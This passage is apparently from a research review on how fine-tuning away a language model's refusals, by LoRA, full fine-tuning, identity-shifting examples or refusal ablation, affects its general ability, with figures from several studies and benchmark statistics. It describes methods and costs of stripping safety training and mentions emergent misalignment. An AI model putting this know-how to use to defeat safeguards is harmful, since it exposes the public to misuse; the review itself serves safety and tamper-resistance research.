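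| LoRA, rank 64 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.5 | 57.9 | 51.2 | 44.6 | 41.4 |

Full fine-tuning led to more forgetting than LoRA at every length, and by the end the model was only 8 points above chance. LoRA at rank 16 lost little until the last column. This fits the formula well, since forgetting increases with the number of steps and with rank. A higher rank gives training more directions in which to move the weights.

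LoRA's advantage comes partly from learning less. After four passes, the rank-16 LoRA model solved 36 percent of a set of programming problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 47 percent. But the rank-256 LoRA model solved 50 percent and still kept 12 points more of its general accuracy than the fully fine-tuned model.

The results for mathematics were different. After 16 passes, the rank-256 LoRA and fully fine-tuned models had almost the same general accuracy, at 56.7 and 55.9 percent. Full fine-tuning also reached its best maths scores sooner, after two to four passes. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for programming and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics, but they don't claim a general rule.

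"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" includes an experiment on a mix of conversations, maths, science and code. It is the paper's most relevant experiment for safety removal because the mix resembles the data that people use to make a chat model. Forgetting was mild overall. The fully fine-tuned model had forgotten less than the LoRA models after two passes through the data, and had forgotten the most only after six. The title fairly summarises long runs on a narrow subject, but not short runs on mixed data.

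Later work also gives mixed results. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning (6.6 against 5.3 on the paper's measure), while in another it forgot much less (0.4 against 2.7).

### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked inside the weights for the cause of the difference. A weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each with its own direction and strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest components and left their directions almost unchanged. LoRA added strong new components that resembled none of the original ones. The researchers call these new components intruder dimensions, and found them in Llama models trained on code, maths and instructions, and in RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained to classify text.

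LoRA generally still forgot less, even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, so its advantage is more than a side effect of learning less. But as the learning rate for RoBERTa rose, the LoRA models gained more intruder dimensions and eventually forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Changing LoRA's scaling factor also made forgetting much worse without affecting accuracy on the new task, so measuring only that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

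The number of intruder dimensions had a correlation with forgetting of 0.97 in the RoBERTa runs and 0.59 in the Llama models. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix of the finished models. In a Llama model trained on maths, reducing these dimensions to 30 percent of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the maths task by only 0.1 percent. Weakening ordinary components of similar strength increased the forgetting.

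This is good evidence that some of the forgetting was unnecessary. The training moved the weights further than the new task required, in directions that interfered with older abilities. If removing safety training with LoRA works the same way, the model could lose abilities it didn't need to lose, as the third view predicts. But the study did not include a model that had lost its refusals.

Repeated fine-tuning is a separate risk. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, adding each LoRA update to the weights before starting the next, the LoRA models lost their earlier skills much faster than the fully fine-tuned one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. People often fine-tune open-weight models that others have already fine-tuned, so a model without its safety training may get steadily worse even if removing that training did little damage.

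### Staying close to the model's own answers

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in which weights they train. Training methods also differ in where the training answers come from, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this strongly affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own.

They trained a small Qwen 2.5 chat model, with 3 billion weights, on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. They measured forgetting with six tests, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. With reinforcement learning, scores on these tests hardly changed as the model got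 better at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning they fell substantially, most sharply in the maths experiment, where even small gains came with large losses.

What best predicted the forgetting was how much the model's answers had changed *on the new task*. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible answer:

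KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

If a model gives two answers equal probability, the divergence is 0.02 when training shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 when it shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting across the language-model runs, and 96 percent in a toy experiment with images of digits, where the team could train to completion many times.

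The toy experiment also explains why reinforcement learning did better. The model had to label each digit as odd or even, and any odd digit counted as a correct label for an odd one, so many labels were correct. Supervised training forced the model towards one arbitrary set of labels, while reinforcement learning let it settle on correct labels it already favoured. When the researchers instead used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's existing habits, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the answers the model is trained on, not from the algorithm. The team also tried a method that samples the model's own answers and trains on the correct ones without penalising the wrong ones. It preserved earlier abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning.

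The quadratic account does not predict these results well. In the toy experiment, the size of the weight change, weighted by an estimate of curvature on the old task, explained only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones caused a lot. The formula allows for this in principle, because forgetting also depends on the direction of the change, but the curvatures are so hard to estimate that the formula is of little use for prediction. It is still a good guide to the effect of changing only the learning rate or the number of steps.

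The relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL divergence and forgetting is probably specific to tasks that the model was already willing to attempt. It isn't clear how it applies to safety removal, where the new task is answering harmful requests. Suppose training lowers a model's probability of refusing such requests from 0.99 to 0.01. That change alone gives a divergence of about 4.5, before counting any change in how the answers read. If forgetting depended only on this number, every successful removal would do severe damage, but refusal ablation removes refusals without doing so.

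A model may still lose more when the method that makes it comply also replaces its style, length and vocabulary than when its answers stay close to what it would have written itself. Harmful examples usually come from another model or a person, so supervised training on them teaches the model to imitate their style as well as to comply. That would explain why trivia ratings fell after fine-tuning but hardly moved after refusal ablation, which uses no example answers. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, should avoid some of this loss.

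### Lower scores after LoRA

The studies so far did not concern refusals, but *The Art of (Mis)alignment* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) does. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 390 harmful requests, using six methods, and tested each model's general ability before and after. Averaged over four tests and four models, the originals scored 74.7 percent. The average was 68.5 percent after LoRA and 69.9 percent after QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model. After the other four methods, it was between 73.6 and 75.7 percent.

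The table shows the results in percent before and after LoRA fine-tuning. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two actions would achieve a practical goal.

| Model | MMLU | School maths (GSM8K) | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 → 62.7 | 75.0 → 68.8 | 85.2 → 66.1 | 78.0 → 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.4 → 54.5 | 50.0 → 48.4 | 79.7 → 84.0 | 74.5 → 61.8 |
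| GLM-4-9B | 69.1 → 64.7 | 70.3 → 60.9 | 89.2 → 84.2 | 84.3 → 68.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 → 71.2 | 76.6 → 71.9 | 88.0 → 83.4 | 73.2 → 72.0 |

This is compatible with the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. The table shows that LoRA can reduce a model's ability, but not whether full fine-tuning would have reduced it more. Zhang and colleagues measured only how harmful their fully fine-tuned models were, not their ability.

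The size of the losses still needs explaining. In the 2023 experiments MMLU scores changed by at most 1 point, but here they fell in all four models, by up to 7 points. Too much data can't be the reason, because the runs amount to only about 2,000 examples, counting repeats. That is far fewer than in any of the experiments by Biderman and colleagues, where LoRA did little damage in the first few passes through the data.

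The tests explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trace the losses mainly to Llama 3.1, which no longer kept to the required answer format. On BoolQ, 21.6 percent of its answers broke the format. If the grader counted all of those as wrong and the model did as well as before on the rest, it would score 66.8 percent, close to the 66.1 percent it got. So the model apparently understood the passages as well as before. Biderman and colleagues would not have seen this problem, because their tests compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of asking the model to write one.

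However, the researchers did not see such format errors in the other three models, two of which also had large drops in their scores. GLM-4 fell by 16 points on PIQA and Mistral by 13, and both lost at least 4 points on MMLU. Either these two models lost some real ability, or their scores fell for another reason that nobody has identified.

The maths scores are weak evidence. Each is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 problems. If so, Llama 3.1 solved four fewer problems, and chance could explain every change in the maths column. The average score rose by a point after one method, but nearly all of that rise comes from the maths scores, so it could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, suggest instead that safety removal may have restored some ability.

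The remaining possible explanation is the training settings. Two of the six methods are preference methods, which learn from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They also used LoRA at the same rank, but the models' average scores fell by at most 1 point, so the low-rank form of the change can't by itself explain the damage. The supervised methods used a learning rate nearly seven times as high as the preference methods did. By the quadratic formula, that would make the forgetting more than forty times as large, all else being equal.

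The two remaining supervised methods used the same high learning rate but lost less than 1 point on average. They train different sets of parameters, so the same rate may move the model less, but the study doesn't report how far the weights moved. The six methods also removed different numbers of refusals, so their losses weren't measured at the same compliance rate. The team used default settings from standard software without searching for better ones, so the results describe LoRA as a casual user might run it rather than at its best.

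Zhang and colleagues also trained altered models to refuse again. In one case, doing this with LoRA lowered a Llama 3.1 model's average score from 77.5 to 55.8 percent, a much larger drop than any in the removal experiments. This suggests that the loss of ability has little to do with the loss of refusals. When the team alternated between removing and restoring refusals for five rounds, ability declined modestly, which is consistent with the experiments that trained models on several tasks in a row.

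### From long runs to short ones

General research on forgetting has studied much longer training runs than are needed to remove safety training. The shortest run on raw text by Biderman and colleagues took about 320 steps, each on 192 long passages, and a single pass over the programming questions covers 73 million tokens. By comparison, three passes over a hundred 200-token answers cover 60,000 tokens, and Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals in six steps.

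Under the simple formula, forgetting after 6 steps would be between 50 and 2,800 times smaller than after 320 steps at the same learning rate. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified mathematical model of a language model's attention layers in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. Their results suggest a threshold in the size of a LoRA update, below which the network forgets little and above which it forgets a lot. A very short run might never reach that threshold. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the number of intruder dimensions grew with the amount of training data before levelling off, which also gives some support to the idea that shorter runs forget less.

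But the losses researchers measured after short safety removal runs are not thousands of times smaller. Trivia ratings fell by up to 23 points after LoRA training on 51 harmful examples, and school maths scores fell by 4 to 5 points in some models after training on ten. There are at least three possible reasons.

Someone fine-tuning on very few examples can compensate with a higher learning rate or many more passes over the data, and either brings the total change to the weights closer to that of a long run. A handful of similar examples also pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, whereas varied data pushes them in many directions that partly cancel. A small, repetitive training set can therefore do more damage per step than a large, varied one.

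The third reason is that the two kinds of study measured different things. Biderman and colleagues started from a base model, which had no instruction tuning to lose, and tested knowledge and common sense with multiple-choice questions. Stripped models have mostly done well on such tests too. Their losses after short runs appear mainly in written answers, multi-step maths and answer format, which depend more on instruction tuning.

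The direction of the effects carries over best to fine-tuning that removes refusals. More steps, higher learning rates and repeated rounds of training increase forgetting in most of these experiments, and nothing about refusals should reverse that. The ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning carries over poorly, because it already changes with the subject, the learning rate and the length of the run. In the experiment with mixed data, full fine-tuning did less damage than LoRA in the shorter runs.

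A direct test would remove refusals from the same model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, search for good settings for each, and compare the resulting models' abilities at the same compliance rate. Hossain and colleagues have run most of the necessary training for TamperBench, but their main results can't be used to compare the losses because they limit how much ability a model may lose. They report that loosening this limit from 10 to 20 percent raised the highest harmfulness scores, most noticeably for two small Qwen3 models. At least for those two, the most compliant versions the search found had lost more than 10 percent of their ability.

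## How the content of the training data affects what remains

Two training runs with the same method and settings can produce very different models if their examples differ. Three kinds of examples weaken or remove refusals: harmful requests with answers that comply, examples that shift the model's identity, and ordinary harmless questions and answers that a company might use to adapt a model to its work. The Safety Gap Toolkit's ratings fell after both harmful and harmless training, so they don't establish which features of the examples matter.

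### Three kinds of data on the same models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested all three kinds of training data on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which are now several generations old. The team wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it also gives the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, from 1 to 10.

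| Training examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 0.3 → 50.0 | 1.8 → 88.8 | – |
| 100 harmful | 0.3 → 80.0 | 1.8 → 91.8 | 8.00 → 7.46 |
| 10 identity-shifting | 0 → 72.1 | 0 → 87.3 | 8.00 → 6.62 |
| About 50,000 harmless, answers by an older OpenAI model | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 | 8.00 → 6.68 |
| About 15,000 harmless, answers by people | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 | – |

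The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. For the identity-shifting examples, the table shows the highest rate among several training lengths.

The drop in MT-Bench score didn't increase with the number of refusals removed. The 100 harmful examples removed the most refusals but lowered the score least, by about half a point. The harmless examples removed far fewer refusals and lowered the score by 1.3 points. The drop didn't increase with the amount of training either. The identity-shifting run lowered the score most, although it used only a fifth as many examples as the harmful run and a five-hundredth as many as the harmless run, counting repeats.

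The content of the examples is therefore the most likely explanation, but not the only one. OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes over the data, so other settings may have differed between the runs. Each score also comes from a single model, without error bars, and the difference between 6.62 and 6.68 is too small to be meaningful. A loss of 1.3 points is harder to dismiss because it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to about that of Llama-2-13B-Chat, which scored 6.65.

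Qi and colleagues were not surprised that harmless data lowered the score. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on high-quality answers and human feedback, and training it again on a different instruction dataset may undo some of that tuning. They conclude that the models kept good general abilities and did not produce repetitive or broken text. The harmfulness rates support this conclusion, because an answer scored 5 only if it carried out the request in full, though the judge did not check whether the answers were correct.

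### Refusal and the assistant's identity

GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out most harmful requests after training on the ten identity-shifting examples, even though none of them contains a harmful request. When the team only described the new identity in the prompt, without the training, neither original model gave an answer that scored 5, and the description often triggered a refusal.

One interpretation is that refusal is part of a persona learned in safety training, that of an assistant that cites principles when it declines a request. Fine-tuning that replaces this persona with one that has no such principles would then remove the refusals too, even if the training data contained no harmful answers.

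The experiment supports this account but does not rule out other explanations. Some of the examples also taught the model to start its answers with a fixed phrase of agreement, and the later work on opening words showed how much such a start can weaken refusals by itself. Qi and colleagues also kept the new identity in the prompt when they tested the trained models. The models might still have refused under their old identity, which would mean the training had added a second persona without removing the first.

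Identity-shifting examples also work less reliably than harmful ones. The team repeated the Llama-2 experiments with LoRA and two other methods that train only small additions to the model. With LoRA, both kinds of example worked about as well as with full fine-tuning. With the other two methods, harmful examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to 68 and 42 percent, but identity-shifting examples raised it only to 14 percent with one method and not at all with the other. Identity-shifting examples also had much less effect on the newer models that Goel and colleagues trained. Replacing a model's persona may take a larger change to the model than teaching it to comply through direct examples. That would fit the larger MT-Bench loss, but the paper doesn't report how much the weights changed.

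### How a model copies the form of its examples

Fine-tuning makes the tokens in its examples more likely, including the special token that ends an answer, so a model trained on short examples learns to stop early. If the chance that an answer ends after any given sentence rises from 5 to 50 percent, the average answer shrinks from 20 sentences to 2. The model may still give the right facts a high probability in later sentences, but it usually stops before reaching them.

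Fine-tuning also shifts the tone, layout and depth of a model's answers towards those of the training examples. A hundred examples on a hundred subjects have few facts in common, so their effects on the model's factual knowledge mostly don't accumulate. But if they all have the same form, every training step pushes the model towards that form. Careless or shallow examples can therefore make a model's answers less helpful even if it has lost no knowledge.

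This could explain much of the pattern on MT-Bench. The answers to ordinary requests in the identity-shifting examples are a few short sentences at most, and the answers in the larger harmless set came from a model weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that copied either would write worse answers than before. Qi and colleagues did not measure the length or style of the answers, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

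Their tests on legal questions support the same conclusion. After training on the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on all four tasks that called for a yes, a no or a choice from a list, by 2 to 11 points. It did better on all three tasks with free-form answers, by 1.5 to 9 points. In one case, the original model answered a request for relevant court cases with hypothetical ones, while the fine-tuned model cited real ones. The training examples were also free-form answers, which may explain the difference. The team suggests another possible explanation, that the effect on each task depends on how OpenAI's earlier tuning had covered it. These results are the reverse of the toolkit's, where multiple-choice scores held steady and written answers got worse.

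### Telling a change of style from forgetting

A model may score lower on a task because it has lost an ability or because it has stopped showing it, and the score alone can't be used to tell which. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two with a recovery test. They briefly train the model on part of the old task, then test it on the rest. If the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge, and they call the loss spurious forgetting.

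For a controlled test, the researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other details. They trained a model from scratch on the details of 100,000 of these people, and it learned to answer questions about them with nearly 100 percent accuracy. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10 percent.

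Next, they retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions, in a single pass, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent for copies taken from the first 150 steps and to 96 percent for those from the end. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the other half, since one invented person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. The model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped producing them in response to those questions.

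Zheng and colleagues also applied the idea to refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten identity-shifting examples, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 100 percent to 0. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's own refusals then raised the share to about 99 percent. This fits the view that the refusals had been suppressed rather than erased. It is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have scored just as well.

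*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points to earlier work in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities, and concludes that accuracy at one moment in training can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. If a model writes short answers after its safety training is removed, the simplest check is to ask for longer ones. If the quality recovers, fine-tuning changed the model's style rather than erasing what it knew.

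The recovery test works best for facts. With a skill such as multi-step arithmetic, training on some problems also helps with others, so a recovered score could mean that the model has relearned the skill rather than kept it. If the skill returns after very little training, though, the model had probably kept most of it.

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested whether their lower ratings could be reversed. Whether a model has lost ability or only style matters for decisions about release. A person who can remove a model's refusals can also ask it for more detail or train it on better answers, so a loss of style offers little protection against misuse.

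### Harmless speech and the question of general damage

A fine-tuned model might give more harmful answers because it is damaged in general. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) raise this possibility about models that take spoken questions in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. A model too damaged to follow instructions properly might also fail to refuse, in which case the increase in harmful answers would not be evidence of a specific effect on refusal.

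To check, they measured reasoning as well as safety. They had used LoRA to fine-tune three audio models on harmless spoken questions, and the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on which recordings they chose. They then tested a badly affected version of each model on spoken versions of four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

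| Model | Harmful answers | BIG-Bench Hard | Change on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 → 65.6 | 63.7 → 58.4 | −5.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 → 24.4 | 52.5 → 48.5 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 → 30.1 | 59.5 → 60.2 | +0.7 |

The fine-tuning changed safety much more than reasoning, and Roh and colleagues conclude that it damaged refusal specifically. The result for Qwen2.5-Omni best supports this conclusion, since its harmful answers rose by 30 points with no loss of reasoning.

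The results for the other two models are less reassuring. All four tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Audio Flamingo 3 scored close to that before any fine-tuning, so this test could show little loss. Kimi-Audio lost about two-fifths of its score above chance. On a task about who is telling the truth, it fell from 68.0 to 51.6 percent. Its training examples had single-letter answers, so some of the fall may come from a change in the form of its answers, but the study didn't test for that.

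Another experiment in the same study is stronger evidence against general damage than the reasoning scores are. When the team added a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful answers fell to between 0 and 0.6 percent in all three models. A model that could no longer follow instructions would not have changed its behavior in response to this one. It remains unclear whether the models still answered harmless questions under that instruction, since refusing everything would produce the same figures.

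The form of the examples also affected safety. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on answers that included written reasoning, harmful answers to the same requests rose by less than 1 point. The models sometimes began to comply, then changed course while reasoning. This suggests a model can pick up useful habits from its examples as readily as bad ones, though the team did not report reasoning scores for these versions.

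### Incoherent answers after narrow training

General damage may also show up as incoherent text. The most relevant figures come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the flawed code was presented as educational. The purpose of the flawed code therefore seems to have mattered, which fits the idea that training examples can change a model's persona.

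These studies usually measure coherence to exclude incoherent answers. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment (how well it accords with human values). An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in this field, reports the counts for models trained on two sets of odd but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Each model gave 1,200 answers, 150 to each of eight prompts.

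With the aesthetic set, 918 answers were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. With the scatological set, 1,039 were coherent, and 47 of those were misaligned. About 23 percent of answers with the aesthetic set and 13 percent with the scatological set failed the coherence test, several times as many as were misaligned. Reporting only the misaligned share of coherent answers would leave out this more common problem.

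It is unclear how much of this the training caused without the same counts for the original models. A pass also tells us little about ability, because an answer only has to be intelligible, not good, to score above 50. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses a stricter test, whether a model answers consistently when asked the same question several times, and finds that narrowly trained models contradict themselves. But those models learned odd preferences or bad behaviour, not to comply with harmful requests, so we can't assume that models stripped of their safety training are incoherent at the same rates.

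### Does harmless data in the mix preserve ability?

Many training sets combine harmful and harmless examples. The harmless ones might preserve ability by giving the model practice at ordinary tasks, or they might only dilute the harmful ones, so that each training step changes both refusals and ability less. To test this, a model trained on the mix could be compared with one trained only on the harmful examples, at the point where both comply with harmful requests at the same rate. The model trained on the mix would be more capable if the harmless examples preserve ability, and equally capable if they only dilute the harmful ones.

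A theorem in Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, suggests that the two kinds of example need not compete. It concerns a model trained on a new task together with a second dataset that is meant to preserve earlier behaviour:

extra loss on the new task ≤ λ × Σ (frequency of prompt × divergence between the two answers)

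Here λ is the weight given to the second dataset, and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero, and the model can in principle learn both perfectly. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to comply with harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit both datasets and that training finds the best solution, but neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

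Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on the base version of Llama-2-7B. They describe the behaviour to be preserved as safety, but they represented it with general instructions answered by GPT-4, so their results apply at least as much to ordinary ability. Mixing in similar instructions kept the model closer to its earlier training, and with identical prompts, answers by GPT-4 preserved more than answers by an older OpenAI model. These results support using harmless data to preserve earlier behaviour, but they also show that such data helps less when its answers differ in style or quality from those the model learned before. However, the team measured the loss on training data, not performance on any benchmark.

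Zheng and colleagues likewise found that mixing in some of the old questions let their model recover its accuracy on the original task. Preservation could also explain why, in the series by Goel and colleagues, a larger share of harmful examples made ordinary answers somewhat worse without consistently increasing harmful ones. However, that series lacks scores for the models before fine-tuning.

Other studies of mixed data don't show how the mix affects ability. Qi and colleagues added refusals to each of their three kinds of data, and harmful answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 92 to as little as 23 percent with the harmful examples and from 87 to 13 percent with the identity-shifting ones, but they did not test the ability of these models. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), who studied a defence in *Safe LoRA*, used MT-Bench after training on harmful examples alone but a summarising task after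 training on a mix, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

None of these teams ran a controlled experiment on the effect of adding harmless examples. Such an experiment would train the same model on the same harmful examples, with and without harmless ones, and test several abilities in versions that comply with harmful requests equally often. It would also need to vary the quality and length of the harmless answers, because good ones might preserve abilities that short or careless ones would reduce.

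## What standard benchmarks fail to show

Most of the evidence that models stripped of safety training keep their abilities comes from a few benchmarks, mainly MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These can miss a real loss or suggest one that isn't there. Tests of compliance are also flawed, which matters because a fair comparison needs models that comply equally often.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

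Tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, as MMLU and WMDP usually are, ignore everything else the model might write. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.004, the other three letters 0.001 each, and all other openings a combined 0.993. Its answer is scored as correct, although it would almost never write that letter.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers to questions about school maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules. When the model wrote its own answers to new questions, they were about as wrong as the ones it had trained on. When it had to choose between the true answer and five wrong ones, it still gave the true answer's letter more probability. A test scored by letters would therefore have found the model's knowledge intact and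 missed the wrong answers it wrote.

That team trained its model to write wrong answers, which is an extreme case, but harmless training can have a similar effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained two Qwen models on school science questions whose answers are single letters. At best, accuracy on such questions rose from 78 to 87 percent in the smaller model and from 86 to 91 percent in the larger one. Some of the models trained this way also answered harmful requests with single letters, but nobody could have known this from the rise in accuracy.

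Research on compression suggests another reason the toolkit's trivia ratings might have fallen, besides the judge disliking the fine-tuned models' style. Compression makes a model smaller, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, and usually involves no examples to imitate. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressed models did significantly worse than the originals on MT-Bench even when their accuracy on other benchmarks was similar. Small changes to the weights can therefore lower the quality of written answers without much effect on accuracy. It is unknown whether a short fine-tuning run changes the weights in a comparable way.

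### How large a fall can chance produce?

TamperBench uses 560 MMLU-Pro questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets about 45 percent of them right. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

A relative loss of 10 percent would lower the score by 4.5 points, to 40.5 percent, which also has a standard error of 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points, so the fall is only about 1.5 standard errors. If fine-tuning had no effect, chance would still produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

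This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Since the model answers the same questions before and after fine-tuning, a paired comparison is possible, in which only the answers that switch between right and wrong count. If b answers are newly wrong and c are newly right, the net fall is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table applies both methods to the same fall of 25 questions in 560. The numbers of switched answers are invented.

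| Comparison | Newly wrong | Newly right | Fall, in points | Standard error | Fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | – | – | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Paired, few answers switch | 45 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Paired, many answers switch | 112 | 87 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

A result usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as more than chance. The fall in score easily meets that standard if few answers switched between right and wrong, but not if many did. Readers can't tell how many switched from two average scores, so researchers need to publish the counts or the answers themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that anyone comparing models report the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

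Even a published standard error may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small. If the 1.4-point standard error in the table were too small by that much, the true one would be between 2.4 and 3.6 points, and the fall would no longer be clear. One common mistake is to treat related questions as independent, when ten rewordings of one question give less information about a model than ten separate questions.

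### Equal averages, different answers

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning, and 60 answers go from right to wrong while 55 go from wrong to right. Its score falls by 0.5 points. The standard error of that change is about 1.1 points, so the drop is not statistically significant even in a paired comparison. That is the right conclusion about the average, but 115 answers have switched between right and wrong. If the model originally got 500 questions right, it now gets 12 percent of those wrong.

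Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that it matters when a model loses some knowledge while gaining other knowledge, because one fact can't replace another. For example, remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers switch between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases. In 145 cases, the two had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these, some answers had switched. The median share of switched answers across all 145 was 7.2 percent. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers were newly wrong and 34 newly right. An exact tie is more likely to happen by chance on a test that short, and compression may switch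 more or fewer answers than fine-tuning does.

Harmon and colleagues counted exchanges in models that had been through ordinary further training, and tried to separate real forgetting from lucky guesses. Someone guessing among k options gets one answer right by luck for every k − 1 wrong. The share of lucky answers before training is therefore the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the share expected to become newly wrong by chance:

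expected by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the invented example, accuracy falls from 50 to 49.5 percent. With ten options per question, chance accounts for 28 of the 60 newly wrong answers, leaving 32 that look like forgetting. With four options, chance would account for 84, more than the 60 that occurred, so there would be no evidence of forgetting. This correction for chance assumes that the model makes a new guess each time. A lightly fine-tuned model probably repeats many of its old guesses, in which case the correction also removes some real losses.

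Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning produced gains in maths and losses that were largest in culture and general knowledge, so an average over all subjects would have hidden some of both. Chat models given a small amount of further training on written-out reasoning showed little forgetting and little gain. This supports the view that a short training run causes almost no loss, though the training taught reasoning rather than compliance. They also warn that when a model gets a question newly wrong, the knowledge may have become harder to bring out rather than disappeared.

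The main studies of safety removal have compared average scores. Researchers could also count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, using the answers the models have already given, without any new training.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Hossain and colleagues rely on MMLU-Pro because when a model's score on it fell by 10 percent or more, its scores for instruction following (IFEval), conversation (MT-Bench), mathematics and coding usually fell by similar amounts. MMLU-Pro scores fell that far in 28 of the 48 combinations of model and tampering type they tested. The 79 to 89 percent agreement they report therefore amounts to 22 to 25 of those 28 cases, depending on the test.

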